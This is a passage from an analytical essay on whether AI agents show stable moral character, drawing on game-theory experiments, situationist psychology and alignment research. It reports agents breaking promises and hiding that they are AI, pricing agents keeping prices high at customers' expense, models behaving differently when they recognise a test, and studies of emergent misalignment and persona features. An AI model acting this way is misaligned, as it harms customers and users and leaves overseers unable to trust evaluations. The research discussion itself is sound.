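People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for a kind of AI agent that could overcome it. They recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Both players got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Every student played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and before each round the two partners exchanged four messages in their own words.

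Some students played with other students, and the rest played with one of three kinds of agent built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers told the "cooperative" agents to maximise both players' payoffs and the "selfish" agents to maximise only their own. They told the "fair" agents to put their own payoffs first but also to care about fairness and their partners. The instructions did not mention keeping or breaking promises.

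Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. In their four groups of 144, players agreed to cooperate in most rounds, and then many of them went back on it:

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another student** | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| **Fair agent** | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
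| **Cooperative agent** | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| **Selfish agent** | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with each other, and significantly less with cooperative or selfish agents. They broke more of their promises to fair agents than to people, but they also reached more agreements with fair agents. Students made and kept an agreement in about 41% of rounds with other students, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish agents. We calculated these figures by multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements that students kept.

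The cooperative agents, which kept every promise, therefore got much less cooperation than the fair agents, which broke about one in ten. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, since students rated cooperative agents the most trustworthy, at an average of 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for other students. Wang and colleagues also paid students a bonus for correctly guessing how often the others in their group had cooperated. Guesses were highest among students who played with fair agents, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents had established a norm of cooperation. With cooperative agents, guesses were split, perhaps because some students expected others to reciprocate and some expected them to take advantage.

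The researchers' explanation is that fair agents, like people, cooperate but stop if others don't. A student who is sure a partner will cooperate can defect and get 80 points instead of 70. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that the broken promises themselves helped. The agents also differed in what they wrote, and the fair and cooperative agents never played in the same city. With informed students, the fair agents played in Xi'an and the cooperative ones in Kunming, so some of the difference may come from the students. The evidence for the match between fair agents and people is stronger. When students did not know what their partners were, the fair-agent and human groups both played in Xi'an, and their cooperation rates again did not differ significantly.

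The paper calls the fair agents' breaches strategic, which suggests that they promised cooperation in order to exploit their partners. Ten people with research experience in game theory disagreed with that interpretation after reading the reasoning that the agents wrote before they defected. On the same scale from −3 to 3, they rated deliberate exploitation −2.6 on average as a motive, against 1.6 for avoiding risk and 1.0 for avoiding an unequal result. If that reasoning led the agents to defect, most of the breaches weren't lies on Marsili's account, because the agents agreed in good faith and then lost confidence in their partners. The agents still weren't models of honesty, because the researchers had told all of them not to reveal that they were AI assistants.

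The ranking also depends on whose cooperation we count. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and they do badly only on a measure that includes what their partners did. The S# study used such a measure, mutual cooperation, on which an agent scores lower when others take advantage of it.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Honesty and cooperation conflict more directly when an agent has to disclose that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could not send messages. About half played with another person and half with S++. In each half, the researchers told some players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine and told the others the opposite. This separated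 the effect of the partner's play from the effect of what people believed the partner was.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot S++ and in 41% with another person, mainly because cooperation between two people declined as the game went on. Believing that they were facing a bot made no significant difference to players' cooperation in the first round, but in the second and third they cooperated less with a supposed bot, regardless of what it had done so far. Over the whole game, players cooperated about ten percentage points less when they learned that S++ was a bot, which eliminated its advantage. The researchers told 190 other players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had no effect.

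Disclosure also changed how the program played. S++ began with an aspiration of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and lowered it as people defected. Its aspiration fell further when people knew they were playing with a program, which made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Both groups faced the same code, so the difference between the groups can't reflect a difference in the program's character.

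S++ did not lie to anyone in this experiment, because it sent no messages and the researchers supplied the false descriptions. Outside a laboratory, whoever deployed the program would decide whether to disclose that it was a machine, and they could make a case for concealing it. Among people who played with S++, those who cooperated more also earned more, so disclosure probably cost the players money as well. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that only the people who deal with such machines could authorise them to pass as human. Asking for permission in a particular case would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, though they admit that hidden machines are more troubling. Unlike people dealing with a hidden machine, an audition jury can see the screen and knows that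 it is missing some information.

Honesty isn't always this much of a disadvantage. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 234 people, most of whom knowingly played with the language model GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Without messages, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. People who could talk before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the AI, but by the last games this gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

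The AI's conduct hardly changed between these conditions. It opened by cooperating in about 90% of games or more, with or without messages. When cooperation broke down in the silent games, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. The rise from 49% to 84% therefore came from the people, who had presumably learned from the conversation what to expect. The researchers ran the silent games in Birmingham and the games with conversation and an AI in Lancaster, but location alone is unlikely to explain a 35-point difference between two groups of British undergraduates. The experiment included no silent games between two people, so it can't show whether there would have been a machine penalty without conversation.

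The S# study's definition of honesty requires carrying out threats as well as keeping promises. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, players who offered to cooperate on condition that their partner did the same kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases. But when a partner defected after being threatened, players carried out the threat in only half of 108 cases. The researchers regard most threats as bluffs. Some players may instead have been forgiving their partner, which is the better way to treat someone who defected once, but the definition would count this as dishonesty. The figures combine statements by people and by the AI, so they don't show how often each failed to follow through.

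Other experiments suggest that whether disclosure reduces cooperation depends on the setting. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three with a bot labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players chose how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared fund. The label had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 5 tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't single out the bot for worse treatment. By contrast, Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on a study in which people showed less trust and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may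 expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If so, a machine that is honest about what it is receives less cooperation than it would if people thought it was human.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

In all these experiments, only the players had anything to gain or lose, but sellers who cooperate with each other also affect their customers. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 10 per unit, to 100 customers. The customers always buy from the cheaper shop and split equally between the two if the prices match.

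| Prices | Profit of first shop | Profit of second shop | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 20** | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| **First charges 19, second 20** | 900 | 0 | 1,900 |
| **Both charge 11** | 50 | 50 | 1,100 |

The shops face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns the most by undercutting a rival that keeps its price at 20, but both earn more when they both charge 20 than when they both charge 11. If undercutting starts a price war, a shop that undercuts once makes 900 in that period and 50 in each later one, or 1,350 over ten periods. It would make 5,000 if both shops kept their price at 20. Together, the shops make 900 more per period by cooperating than by fighting a price war, and all of the extra money comes from their customers.

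Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together without anyone telling them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces much of the research to the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who studied a method called Q-learning in 2020. A Q-learning program estimates what each possible price will earn in the long run, given what both sellers charged last time. After every period, it updates the estimate using the profit it made and the profit it now expects later. If each program tends to respond to a price cut with another cut, both learn that undercutting earns less and keep their prices up. The programs Calvano and colleagues studied had no way to send each other messages, but when one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

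There is some evidence of this outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One would expect this pattern if high prices depend on each program responding to the other.

Language models can keep prices high even in a market where most older learning programs end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a simulated market much like the example, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first paired each of seven standard learning programs with itself and with the others. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices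 near the maximum. So whether programs that learn from profits keep prices high depends heavily on the learning rule and the market.

They then tested language models in different set-ups. When two copies of a model set prices every period after seeing the full record of past prices, including their rival's, they could keep prices well above the competitive level. When two copies saw only a summary of past results and chose, every 25 or 50 periods, the probability of charging each price in a range, their prices moved towards the competitive level. When the researchers mixed set-ups, they sometimes found one agent holding a high price while the other regularly undercut it, with both still charging more than cost. A seller can therefore change how well an agent cooperates with its rival by changing only how the agent receives information, and it would be strange to say that this changes the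 agent's character.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. The agents may have made no agreement, and if they made no promises and told no lies, they have not been dishonest. Their customers still pay too much. By the S# study's standards, an agent is an excellent partner if it keeps its price at 20, never undercuts its rival and punishes a rival that undercuts it.

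These arrangements can also collapse without any agent having a moral motive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which some agents care less than others about future profits. An impatient agent has more reason to take 900 now and accept the price war later, so high prices are harder to sustain. Customers benefit when it breaks the arrangement, but it does so for its own profit.

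### Refusing to take part, and reporting

If several AI agents are working together to break into a company's computers and one of them refuses to help, that agent lowers the group's rate of cooperation by doing the right thing. In the experiment on delegated cheating described earlier, people refused to cheat more often than the machine agents did. Someone who measured only cooperation with the person giving instructions would have ranked the machines higher.

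Refusal is not always a sign of good character either, as the impatient pricing agent shows. We could tell this agent apart from a seller who cares about customers by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each shop can serve only 50 customers and already attracts that many at a price of 20. Cutting the price would then only reduce its profit. The impatient agent would go back to charging 20, but an agent that objected to overcharging would still have a reason to charge less.

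An agent may have enough evidence to justify refusing to follow a rival's price rise, but too little to justify going to the authorities. Dana, the warehouse worker who confessed, knew exactly what she and Lee had done, but a pricing agent usually sees only prices. Two shops may charge the same because their supplier raised its price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents work for 10,000 shops, of which 100 are keeping prices artificially high. If the agents report 90 of these and wrongly report 1% of the others, they will make 90 correct accusations and 99 false ones. A false accusation can ruin an honest shopkeeper, whereas a mistaken refusal costs the agent's owner some profit. In many cases the agent could first refuse and tell the owner why, though this will achieve little if the owner is behind the scheme.

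### Whether the circle was only too small

Those who identify morality with cooperation can reply that the sellers, the workers and the attackers cooperated with too few people. Curry and colleagues make the same argument about loyal bank robbers. On this view, an agent that refuses to overcharge is cooperating with the customers.

The reply works well for the two shops. Customers trade with the shops and help pay for the roads and courts that the shops depend on, so it is fair to count them as partners. The reply also explains why we want sellers to compete, even though competing is a failure to cooperate if we look only at the sellers. Competition is part of an arrangement that benefits nearly everyone, including the sellers, who are themselves customers of other sellers.

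It is less clear how large the circle should be, or why. It could include just the two shops, the town or the whole country, but each choice leaves somebody out. The theory could use the circle whose cooperation produces the greatest benefit, but then its moral standard would be benefit rather than cooperation. Or it could include everyone an action could harm, but then people would count because they could be harmed, whether or not they cooperate.

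The gap between cooperation and moral conduct is hard to avoid when an agreement affects people who can't reciprocate. Suppose two companies agree to bury toxic waste in a cheap container that will leak after 200 years. Everyone alive today gains a little from the lower cost, and none of them will suffer from the leak. The people who will suffer can't offer the companies anything or punish them. The agreement seems wrong even though all possible partners have cooperated.

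A partner in a repeated game can respond to bad treatment, but the people harmed in 200 years can't respond to whoever buried the waste. If we owe them something anyway, cooperation as S# practises it doesn't explain why. A defender might answer that each generation receives something from its ancestors and owes something to its descendants. There is some truth in this, and many people feel such a debt, but it doesn't give the descendants a way to respond.

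Patients with advanced dementia raise a similar difficulty, but the defender has a better answer here. Any of us might develop dementia, so healthy people have a selfish reason to support a system that looks after everyone who does. The system is a form of insurance, and people who contribute to it are cooperating. This answer applies less easily to people born with severe disabilities, because the adults who agree to the scheme already know that they weren't born with one. They might want to insure their future children, but an adult who won't have children lacks that reason to contribute. Few people think that she may therefore ignore a disabled child who needs her help.

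The reply therefore succeeds in many cases, including most that involve prices, but fails in some where the victim is weakest. Cooperation may still be a large part of morality. But a theory that extends moral concern to people who can give nothing back needs another reason for including them, such as their capacity to suffer, and an agent could cooperate well without responding to that reason at all.

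### What a cooperation rate can show

A high rate of cooperation is evidence of good character only if a good agent would cooperate more often than a bad one in the same situation. Suppose half of all agents are decent, meaning they give weight to other people's interests, and half are merely shrewd. The probability that an agent we see cooperating is decent is then the decent agents' cooperation rate divided by the sum of the two groups' rates.

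| Situation | Decent agents cooperate | Shrewd agents cooperate | Chance that a cooperator is decent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner can retaliate** | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| **The partner can't retaliate** | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| **Cooperation cheats outsiders** | 20% | 90% | 18% |

In the first situation, seeing an agent cooperate barely changes our initial estimate of 50% that it is decent. Watching more rounds with the same partner adds little, because a shrewd agent that has found cooperation beneficial will keep cooperating. In the second situation, cooperation is fairly good evidence of decency, and in the third it is evidence against it. The order of these estimates matters, not their exact values. An observer who knows only how often an agent cooperated can't tell which situation the agent is in.

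The comparison also assumes that the cooperation rate is a property of the agent, but the experiments on disclosure and conversation show that much of it can depend on the partner. Looking at what an agent does after a particular event, such as a partner's mistake or an offer that would harm someone else, is safer than looking at how often a pair cooperates overall.

Most of the published games with S# belong in the first row. S#'s partners could retaliate and no outsider had anything at stake, so its loyalty in those games is weak evidence of anything beyond a good strategy. The closest results to the second row involve partners too weak to resist, and S++ exploited those partners.

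## Whether the disposition is stable enough to be a trait

To say that someone has a trait such as honesty is to predict what she will do in new situations, under temptation and when nobody is watching, as well as to describe what she has done. An employer who calls his bookkeeper honest after ten years of correct accounts expects them to stay correct when the auditor is on leave and when she has debts to pay. He would also be surprised to learn that she lies to her tenants.

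According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the philosopher John Doris requires a character trait to be both stable and consistent. A stable trait shows reliably whenever a similar situation recurs. A consistent trait shows across very different situations, including some that make good conduct difficult. The bookkeeper's ten years of correct accounts are evidence of stability, and how she treats her tenants bears on consistency.

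Doris thinks most people fail the consistency requirement. If he is right, it would be unfair to single out machines for failing it.

### How consistent people are

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave over 8,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to be dishonest. *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* describes one set of situations, in which the children took tests unrelated to their schoolwork and could cheat by peeping or by asking friends. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* lists the study among the four that sceptics about character mainly rely on. These sceptics take it to show that a child's honesty depends more on the situation than on the child.

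According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, the sceptics' general claim is that the correlation between a person's behaviour in one situation and in another seldom exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40. Suppose that half of a group of children cheat in each of two situations. With a correlation of 0.30, 65% of those who cheated in one would also cheat in the other, compared with 35% of those who did not. A child's behaviour in the first situation therefore helps to predict behaviour in the second, but a teacher who used it to decide whom to trust would be wrong about 35% of the children.

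Defenders of traits reply that the sceptics chose low estimates, and that traits show in averages over many situations, much as a long exam measures a pupil's ability better than a few questions do. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, the average over *k* situations correlates with the average over *k* new ones at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The middle column below gives this correlation for *r* = 0.30, and the last column shows how well the same average predicts behaviour on a single new occasion.

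| Situations averaged | Correlation with an average over as many new ones | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| **10** | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| **50** | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The calculation assumes that behavior correlates equally across every pair of situations, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, it suggests that both sides are partly right. An employer can learn a lot from a long and varied record about how a bookkeeper will handle hundreds of transactions, but someone depending on her for one important promise learns much less from it, however long it is.

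Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, turned the psychologists' findings into an argument against Aristotle's picture of character. They concentrated on compassion. In one experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65% of participants followed an order to give what they believed were lethal electric shocks. In another version, two authority figures gave conflicting orders, and participants stopped almost at once. The argument rests on how much behaviour varied between conditions, not just on how badly people behaved. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) calls behaviour "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance", and these circumstances often have no moral importance.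 He and Harman conclude that most people have only local traits, such as honesty with an employer's money, rather than honesty in general.

Some of this evidence has weakened. In a well-known study, 88% of people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, but other researchers had trouble replicating the result. In a study of 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. But on average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 people present did so, so the recordings are better evidence that victims get help than that most people are brave.

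Many Aristotelians accept the findings and answer that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Rachana Kamtekar's reply is more useful for judging machines. She argues that a virtuous person responds appropriately to each situation, so her conduct may look erratic to an observer but make sense given her values. Someone who keeps nearly all her promises but breaks one to take a neighbour to hospital hasn't shown that her honesty is unstable. On this view, we can't measure a trait just by counting how often behaviour changes. We also need to know whether the change in situation gave the agent a reason to behave differently.

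### How S#'s loyalty would hold up

The published experiments show that S# has stable loyalty in Doris's sense. In three different games, it typically kept cooperating with a partner once they had cooperated for two rounds. That is also some evidence of consistency, although all three games had an unknown length and a partner who could retaliate. Crandall and colleagues also tested S++ against other programs in 144 games, but they ranked it by points. For most other conditions, we have to infer what the program would do from its published rules.

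| Change in the game | What S# would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Defecting pays more, after cooperation has begun** | Keep cooperating | Inferred |
| **Cooperating pays less, after cooperation has begun** | Press for a larger share | Inferred |
| **Both players know the last round** | Probably cooperate to the end | Inferred |
| **The partner gives in easily from the start** | Exploit the partner | Shown for S++ in Chicken |
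| **The partner loses the power to retaliate later** | Keep cooperating | Inferred |

Suppose S# and its partner have settled into mutual cooperation, earning 3 points each, and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator then jumps from 5 to 50. S# decides whether to keep its current strategy by comparing its recent earnings with its aspiration level. The higher payoff changes neither, so S# would keep cooperating. Few people would be so steady under that temptation.

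S# does much worse when cooperation becomes less rewarding. Suppose instead that the payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 2.6 for both players, through neither's fault, and that S# learns of this. After a long spell of cooperation its aspiration is close to 3, so it rejects the fair bargain of mutual cooperation and considers only bargains that could earn it more. One is to cooperate and exploit on alternate rounds, which would give S# 3.8 points on average and its partner 1.3. If the partner resists, both end up with 1 point a round, and each stretch of play moves the aspiration a tenth of the way towards recent earnings, the aspiration falls to 2.8, 2.62 and then 2.46. S# can return to mutual cooperation only after the third stretch, when its aspiration is below 2.6, although that bargain was available throughout.

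This combination looks more like contentment than loyalty. A husband who is never tempted by anyone else while his marriage is pleasant may still leave when his wife falls ill. People usually think loyalty includes staying when the relationship gets worse, at least for a while, and S# has no mechanism for that.

A known last round would not lead S# to defect either, but S# could not punish a partner who defected in that round.

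How S++ treats a partner that can't or won't retaliate depends on the order of events. S++ exploits a partner that gives in from the start, because it begins by asking for more than a fair share and gets it. If the partner loses the power to retaliate after fair cooperation has begun, S++ already has a payoff that meets its aspiration, so it has no reason to look for more. The partner is equally defenceless in both cases. A person who robbed a helpless stranger but spared a helpless friend would at least have a reason, even if a poor one, but S++ treats the two partners differently only because its aspiration was at a different level when it met them. Its designers can also change the starting level. In the experiment that told people whether they were playing with a bot, S++ began with an aspiration of 3, so it would have had less reason to start by bullying.

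S# therefore has a local trait. It is more reliable than people within its usual range, and its designers have published enough of its rules for anyone to work out roughly where that range ends.

### Language models in altered games

To test whether a language model's disposition is stable, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Payoff units are a good thing to change because they should make no difference. Multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, for example, leaves the game the same.

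Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games in which two copies of a model played suspects under interrogation. The players knew that each game had ten rounds. If both players cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and repeated everything in five languages.

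| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Each row covers all ten scales. In the same game, Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. Han and colleagues conclude that cooperation rates "should not be treated as fixed model traits", which is hard to dispute for Grok. But Claude and Qwen changed much less, by 8 and 10 percentage points, and human cooperation also responds somewhat to the size of the stakes. At least three of the five are also their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better.

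The researchers also gave each player a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, whether the penalties were small or large. Gemini and Claude did so only when the penalties were tiny, and with larger penalties the instruction worked as intended. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. In a story about an interrogation, being "cooperative" may mean helping the police by betraying the other suspect. That might explain Qwen and Grok, but not why the effect reversed in Gemini and Claude as the penalties grew. Whatever the reason, a disposition to cooperate is not very robust if a single ambiguous line can reverse it.

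Some changes in wording are relevant. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) compared neutral games with versions in which defecting was plainly wrong, for example because it meant misreporting earnings to a business partner after signing a contract to report them truthfully. They tested nine models against partners who always cooperated or always defected, and sometimes threatened to end the game early if the model earned too little. All nine cooperated more when the story gave them a moral reason to. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, and Qwen3 235B's rose from 0% to 8%.

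That change counts in the models' favour by Kamtekar's standard, because a signed contract is a reason to report truthfully. The low totals count against them, since the rate of moral choices ranged from 8% to 76% and no model acted morally in every condition. Yet the differences between models were fairly stable. The four that cooperated least in the neutral games, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, also ranked lowest in the moral ones, in the same order. Defenders of human traits look for this pattern in people's average behaviour. It is only modest support here, because the neutral and moral versions used the same two games and the same kinds of partner.

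Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed directly from the situationists. They placed short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant passages before unrelated moral choices. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then decide whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages made the moral choice less likely. The largest average drop, over 30 percentage points, was in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on choices with a clearly right answer. That model also did worse after neutral and pleasant passages, so much of its drop probably came from having extra text to deal with, not from anything like a bad mood. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the rate of moral choices by roughly 10 points at most. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no significant effect when the task was to judge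 other people's conduct.

### Honesty when it costs something

Temptation is a harder test of honesty than a foul smell. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and if you correct the mistake you lose a raise. The raise ranged from $1,000 to $100,000. Each model had to choose the honest or the deceptive option, either straight away or after writing out some reasoning.

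Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and less often the more they stood to lose by being honest. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. In experiments with people, by contrast, time pressure has tended to increase honesty.

Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers often became honest when they reworded a dilemma, asked it again or added random noise to the model's internal activity, while honest answers rarely became deceptive. They conclude that honesty is a stable default to which models tend to return. If so, honesty in these models would resemble a trait.

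Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 dilemmas honestly and 20 deceptively, and gives 80 honest answers again when asked a second time. The same number of answers must have switched in each direction. If ten switched each way, half of the deceptive answers changed but only an eighth of the honest ones. The kind of answer a model gives more often will look more stable by this measure, so in this case the measure adds little information beyond the 80% figure.

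The measurements inside the models are better evidence because they use equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. The researchers took pairs of runs that ended in the same recommendation and moved step by step from one internal state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation held along all 192 paths between honest states but broke down on 31 of the 192 paths between deceptive ones. In a smaller Qwen model, the two kinds of path differed only after they added noise.

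This default is a limited guide to how a model will act. Reasoning changed models' choices from deceptive to honest, but mostly on different dilemmas for each model. Another model, given only the written reasoning, correctly predicted the final choice about 97% of the time when it was honest and 53% when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. The researchers also measured what models recommend, and acknowledge that a model might act differently under stress.

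### Conduct when a model recognises a test

People expect an honest person to behave the same way when nobody is watching. This is hard to test in a language model, because models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models did this better than chance, though less well than a simple human baseline. The models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) all distinguished the two internally. That paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it thought it was being tested.

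*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. Models that say they are being tested often behave more safely, so their test results could look better than their ordinary conduct. But this correlation doesn't show that the suspicion caused the good behaviour, since a task that looks like a test may also be one that obviously calls for care. Experiments that alter a model's internal sense of being tested are more informative. In one by Abdelnabi and Salem, the alteration changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

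According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Behaving badly for the second reason needn't reveal a bad disposition, any more than shooting people in a video game does. However, a player knows for certain that the game isn't real, whereas an agent could mistake a real system for a simulated one. If the agent behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real, its safety depends on its ability to tell the two apart, and a mistake could hurt someone.

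Making tests more realistic will help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks its testers look for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in ordinary use. A well-informed model would therefore have reason to suspect it was being tested, however realistic the details were.

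S# can't distinguish an experiment from any other setting, so it behaves in the laboratory as it would elsewhere in the same game with the same partner.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

One finding suggests that a language model's good and bad conduct are linked, as traits are in a person. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasises the control condition, in which the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course and most of the broad bad behaviour disappeared. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the character of whoever would supply it, since giving flawed code to a customer suggests carelessness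 or malice in a way that a classroom exercise doesn't.

Later work identified directions in models' internal activity that correspond to kinds of speaker, such as a sarcastic or deceitful one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training strengthened these persona features. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona directions during harmful training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding those directions to a model that had not been through this training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

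*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets emergent misalignment as a model acquiring character-level dispositions, because the changes are coherent, persist and carry over to new contexts. This fits Doris's idea of consistency well. A model that learned only to write bad code would have a local trait, but one that also lies and gives harmful advice seems to have something broader.

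Other results are less clear. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave one model six kinds of narrow harmful training, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. All the resulting behaviour was harmful, but some versions of the model described themselves as misaligned while others described themselves as well-aligned. People can also deceive themselves about their character, so this doesn't rule out that a model has one, but it does mean that a model's account of its own character can't be relied on. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that after harmful training, models playing a given persona answered the same question less consistently than before. This suggests that the training partly damages a model's ability to maintain any character, as well as pushing it towards a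 bad one.

### A character or a role

These findings fit the view that training has given the model a character, which is imperfectly consistent, as people's characters are. They also fit the view that the model can play many characters and that training has only made one of them the default.

An actor playing a villain also lies, threatens and steals consistently throughout a play, because the role calls for it. So the breadth of emergent misalignment can't show whether the model has a trait or is playing a role. The speaker features existed before the harmful training, which suggests that the model already had the role available. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence for a role, an earlier finding that models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

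Emergent misalignment is not a failure of stability in the ordinary sense, though, because training changes the model itself. A brain injury can similarly make a kind man cruel without showing that he was never kind. The evidence from prompts counts more against stability, because a prompt leaves the model unchanged. When one line about being selfish or a change of units reverses a model's conduct, that conduct depended at least partly on the situation.

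The role description also allows for a limited kind of trait. Most people deal with a model that a company has set up with instructions that users can't easily change. If that agent stays honest whatever customers say to it, they can rely on its honesty as they would on a local trait, even if the company could have made the same model play a crook. They would then also be relying on the company's choices.

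Researchers could separate the two descriptions by giving a model a role and then testing whether it is honest outside that role. Suppose a tester tells a model to play a ruthless seller in a training exercise for negotiators. Midway through, the trainee drops the exercise, says that he feels ill and asks whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together. A truthful answer would suggest that the model has a disposition to honesty that persists beneath the role. If the model keeps deceiving him because ruthless sellers deceive, that would suggest it has no such disposition apart from the role. A single case would prove little, so the tester would have to repeat the test with many roles and many ways of stepping outside them.

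A second test is whether a model's honesty in one setting predicts its honesty in others. A researcher could rank 20 differently trained models by their honesty in business negotiations, then see whether the ranking held when they gave medical advice, reported on their own mistakes or split a reward with a partner. If models have characters, the ranking should largely hold, including after a change of units or persona. If their honesty depends on context instead, who writes the instructions should predict a model's conduct better than its earlier record does. The comparison needs many situations in each setting, because a single situation is weak evidence of a trait, just as Hartshorne and May could learn little about a child from one test of peeping.

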